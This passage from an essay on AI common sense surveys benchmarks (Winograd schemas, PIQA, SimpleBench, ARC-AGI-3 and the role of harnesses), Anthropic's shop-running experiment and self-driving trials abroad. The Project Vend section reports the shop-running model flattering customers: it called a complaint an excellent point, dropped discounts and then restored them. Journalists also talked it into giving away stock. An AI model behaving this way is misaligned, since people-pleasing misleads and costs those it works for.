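Some critics make much weaker predictions about how machines will perform. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm can mimic judgement, so a high score hardly counts against his view. Roli and colleagues' view is almost as hard to test, because they say that any use a program discovers for an object was already implicit in its vocabulary. Test scores therefore mainly test the views of critics who expected machines to perform badly.

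### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a test that seemed to require common sense. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. The best-known question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if the last word were "small".

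The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of how things fit inside other things. The pairing also defeats simple tricks such as always choosing the nearer noun, which is right for one version and wrong for the other, because the test uses one randomly chosen version of each pair. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word associations could solve. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant.

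The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition took place in 2016 and used 60 pronoun questions of a kind slightly easier to write than the originals. The best of six programs got 58 per cent right. In November 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent on 273 of the original questions with a language model called RoBERTa. People score about 95 per cent.

A language model can answer such questions because it has learned to estimate how probable a piece of text is. One simple method is to replace "it" with each noun and compare the probabilities. If "the trophy is too large" is a more probable ending than "the suitcase is too large", the model chooses the trophy. Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained their model further on about 44,000 similar questions, most of which came from paid online workers.

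Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, doubt that this success shows much common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped design the challenge. They point out that simple associations are enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Some of the questions or their answers may also have been in the models' training text. When other researchers corrected for such flaws, the models' scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

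Kocijan and colleagues' main objection is that the test is narrow. Someone who knows why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase also knows that a smaller suitcase won't help, and can use the same knowledge to pack a car or program a robot that loads boxes. A model trained on thousands of pronoun questions may be able to apply what it learned only to pronouns. They therefore suggested broader tests, such as answering questions about a long document in one's own words or carrying out a new task from spoken instructions. Language models have since become much better at both kinds of task, so the objection is weaker against newer models, but it is still a good reason not to infer general common sense from one kind of question.

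### Questions altered to defeat memory

Later tests deal more directly with objects and people. In *PIQA* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues asked people and models which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. People got 95 per cent right, and the best model at the time got about 77 per cent. Models improved quickly, but many of the questions came from a website of household instructions, so a model might have already read the answers.

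Researchers can check for memorised answers by changing a familiar question so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In one standard test of social understanding, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

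In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar change to school mathematics problems, adding irrelevant remarks to test whether models could ignore them. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis. This is a small failure of the practical judgement that Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realisation. The error may also come partly from a habit learned from school problems, which seldom include numbers the solver doesn't need.

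In one question from SimpleBench, a test that appeared in 2024, a cook puts ice cubes into a hot pan while frying an egg, and the test-taker must say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because the ice would have melted, though the question includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Most of the test's questions are of this kind. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent in November 2025. Nine people averaged 83.7 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, so the remaining gap between models and people is poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but the rise in scores shows that the early failures were not a fixed limit.

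A language model can fail to use what it knows. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this in *SimpleToM* (2024) with short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised what the character did not know, but it correctly predicted the character's next action only 49.5 per cent of the time and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable only 15.3 per cent of the time. It tended to judge people as if they knew what the reader knew. With reminders and guided reasoning, its accuracy rose above 90 per cent on both tasks. Dennett's midnight snack requires using relevant knowledge unprompted, which the model often failed to do even though it had the knowledge.

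### Games without instructions

Somebody may already have written something similar to any question posed in words. ARC-AGI-3 uses no words. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules, the controls or even how to win, and has to work these out by acting and watching what changes.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity, symmetry and things that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers avoided resemblances to existing games. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. To prevent success by luck, the designers ran random play for up to a million moves and required that it solve no level after the first.

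Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depend on how many moves a player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games and between them solved every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that an average human tester scores 48 per cent on the public games.

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.50 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a private set of games in September, and 99.9 per cent when it used OpenAI's method of managing its memory. With that method, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need many more moves than people even after they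 learned to solve the games, which proved wrong within six months.

Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its next moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs as it played. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a path, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nobody had explained the rules to Astra, so its notation for them is good evidence that a program can gain new categories, contrary to what Winograd and Flores argued.

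A defender of Roli and colleagues could reply that the model only combined symbols it already had, and that the games are small worlds with a fixed grid and fixed rules. The second point is fair. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike the outside world, have closed-ended goals and predictable mechanics, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games also differ from those that Samothrakis and colleagues proposed, in which the rules, rewards and even available actions may change abruptly during play. A player of ARC-AGI-3 at least knows from the start that the rules are unfamiliar.

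### What the harness supplies

A language model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model each screen, carries out its moves and controls which parts of its earlier work it can still read. The two scores for Astra come from the same model in different harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to write down anything it will need later. OpenAI found in July that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to recover its plan from brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

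The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning between moves. It also replaces a long history with a summary, so that early discoveries survive. These are Astra's scores at several settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
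| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made a larger difference than reasoning. With reasoning off, the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Oddly, in the standard harness it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without reasoning, it may have written more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness kept, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

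Comparisons between models have to use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games also rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history.

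Whether the robustness lies in the harness or the model depends on what the harness contains. The Decoder reports that a handcrafted harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew, while the same model scored 0 on an unfamiliar game. The makers had put their own understanding of the game into the harness. OpenAI's adapter contains no advice about any game, so the discoveries in it must come from the model, and the adapter only keeps them available.

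Robustness to unfamiliar games is therefore a property of the model and its memory together. The model alone is much less robust when its thinking is interrupted, falling from 98.6 to 62.7 per cent. People also depend on working memory, and few who solved the games would have done well if they had forgotten their plans after each move. This dependence is a practical risk, because a company may use a good model with software that discards what the model has learned, but it has little to do with whether the model is alive.

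### Running a shop and doing research

Unlike a game, running a shop doesn't end with a win, so the shopkeeper has to decide what counts as doing well and keep doing it. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model, which the staff called Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from the company Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

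Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several mistakes that few shopkeepers would make. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius, the AI running the shop, said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from a nearby fridge. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

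None of this required rare knowledge. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please. If so, it needed different training rather than more facts. A person who agreed to every discount might still understand how shops make money.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The company gave Claudius better records of what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became uncommon. But Claudius was still ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until somebody mentioned that an American law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. Few shopkeepers would have known about that law. A trial at *The Wall Street Journal* is more damaging, because the paper's journalists talked Claudius into giving away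 its stock, including a games console. Unlike the memory in OpenAI's adapter, the new checks were based on what people had learned from earlier failures. They made the shop more robust to old mistakes but helped less against the journalists' new tricks.

Research is even more open-ended, since nobody knows the answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers strictly. Still, the agents seem to have been better at carrying out research than at producing results that experts would accept.

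### Driving in another country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues doubted that a self-driving system trained only in the United States could cope in Britain. Several companies have since moved their systems between countries, and the amount of local data they used has varied widely.

Wayve, a London company, adapted its British driving system to American roads. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, after which the system approached its British performance in cities and on highways. It had to learn American signs and right turns at red lights, as well as driving on the other side of the road. Five hundred hours is little for a company to collect, but a person driving an hour a day would need more than 16 months to drive that long. British tourists usually cope with American roads much sooner.

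Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how, in June 2025, a single model drove in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without retraining. The company had no earlier data from 14 per cent of them, or about 13 cities, and only sparse data from outside partners for another 47 per cent. But the model's training data already included driving on both sides of the road, from London, Stuttgart, Tokyo and the San Francisco area, so the test involved new cities more than new traffic systems. People also supervised the driving, and without a count of how often they took over, nobody can tell how well the model drove.

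Local data still seems to help the system. UKTN (2025) reports that it drove in Japan on its first day there, and that a month of Japanese data doubled its performance by the company's own measure.

The closest case to Lehman and colleagues' example is a trial by Nuro, a Californian company that began testing autonomous vehicles in Tokyo in March 2026. Japan drives on the left, and its signs and road markings differ from American ones. Nuro said it had not trained the system on Japanese driving data (Claims Journal, 2026). However, it had earlier sent cars to Japan to collect data and said it planned to train on that data continuously. Both statements could be true if the company kept the Japanese data out of the version it tested, but outsiders cannot check this. TechRepublic's *Nuro Tests Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicles in Tokyo* sensibly calls the trial an early proof point rather than a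 verdict.

The American company Waymo has been more cautious. Before its cars began driving themselves in London in April 2026, people drove them there for tens of thousands of miles, and the company trained its system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). Specialists still sat behind the wheel when the cars began driving themselves. The trial therefore tests how well the system adapts after plenty of local preparation.

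So Lehman and colleagues were too pessimistic if they meant that such a system could not drive abroad at all. No one has yet shown that one can do so safely without local data or a supervisor. Even familiar streets can be difficult. The Associated Press reported that Uber and Wayve opened a taxi service in September 2026 in London, Wayve's home city, with a driver ready to intervene. According to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which cites the magazine *Autocar*, one taxi stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer round it. Human drivers make this mistake too, but they usually notice after a while that the queue isn't moving and look for a reason.

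### Learned or borrowed

These results allow two readings. The first is that machines have learned a good deal of common sense from human records. Text and video contain many traces of how objects behave and what people want, and a system predicts them better if it learns the underlying regularities. Children also learn much of their common sense from other people, and we still regard it as their own. Astra's success is the best evidence for this reading because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no human record contained the rules of the private games.

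On the second reading, AI systems get their competence from living people. People find out what matters by getting hungry, losing money and being late, and they leave records of what they learned. A model can reproduce this judgement where there are many records, but it will fail where there are none. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly, and that their reasoning is therefore tied to their knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

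The foundation also gives a reason for caution about its own benchmarks. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle from an earlier version, it used the correct code for converting numbers into colours without being told it, so it had evidently seen such puzzles before. A developer can also generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the solutions that pass a check. OpenAI could have prepared Astra this way for games like those in ARC-AGI-3, deliberately or not. If it did, part of Astra's score would reflect practice, though the private games would still have been new to it.

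The simple form of the borrowed reading does not easily explain the shop result. Claudius failed there even though people have written a great deal about prices and discounts, while Astra succeeded at games with no written rules. A defender could answer that shopkeepers record their advice but not their practical feel for a bargain, much as Dreyfus's waiter cannot write down how he crosses a room. This is plausible, but it makes the reading harder to test, because a defender could explain any failure by saying that the necessary knowledge was never written down.

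A fairer test would choose tasks beforehand that are equally easy for people but differ in how much has been written about them. *Global PIQA* (2025), by Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and more than 300 colleagues, comes close. It asks practical questions, many about local food and customs, in 116 language varieties. The leading models did well overall but scored up to 37 percentage points lower in languages with little written material. This is what we would expect if models borrow their common sense from human writing. However, a model may also do badly because it doesn't understand the language well, so researchers would also need to ask about the same customs in English.

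Researchers could also train a model only on text from before 1900, then describe a supermarket trolley to it and ask what might go wrong on a sloping car park. An intelligent person from 1900 would soon realise that the trolley could roll away. If the model did as well as such a person across many later inventions, it would be hard to call its competence borrowed, since nobody who wrote its training text had used those inventions.

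On the borrowed reading, machines depend on a steady supply of human experience. A system that gets no new records from people should therefore also become worse at ordinary tasks as the world changes, even if it can keep its own notes and learn from its own mistakes. It should be compared with a person who has lost touch in the same way, such as someone who comes home after 20 years on a remote island. That person would find the shops puzzling at first, but would probably manage within a few weeks by watching what happened and trying things out.
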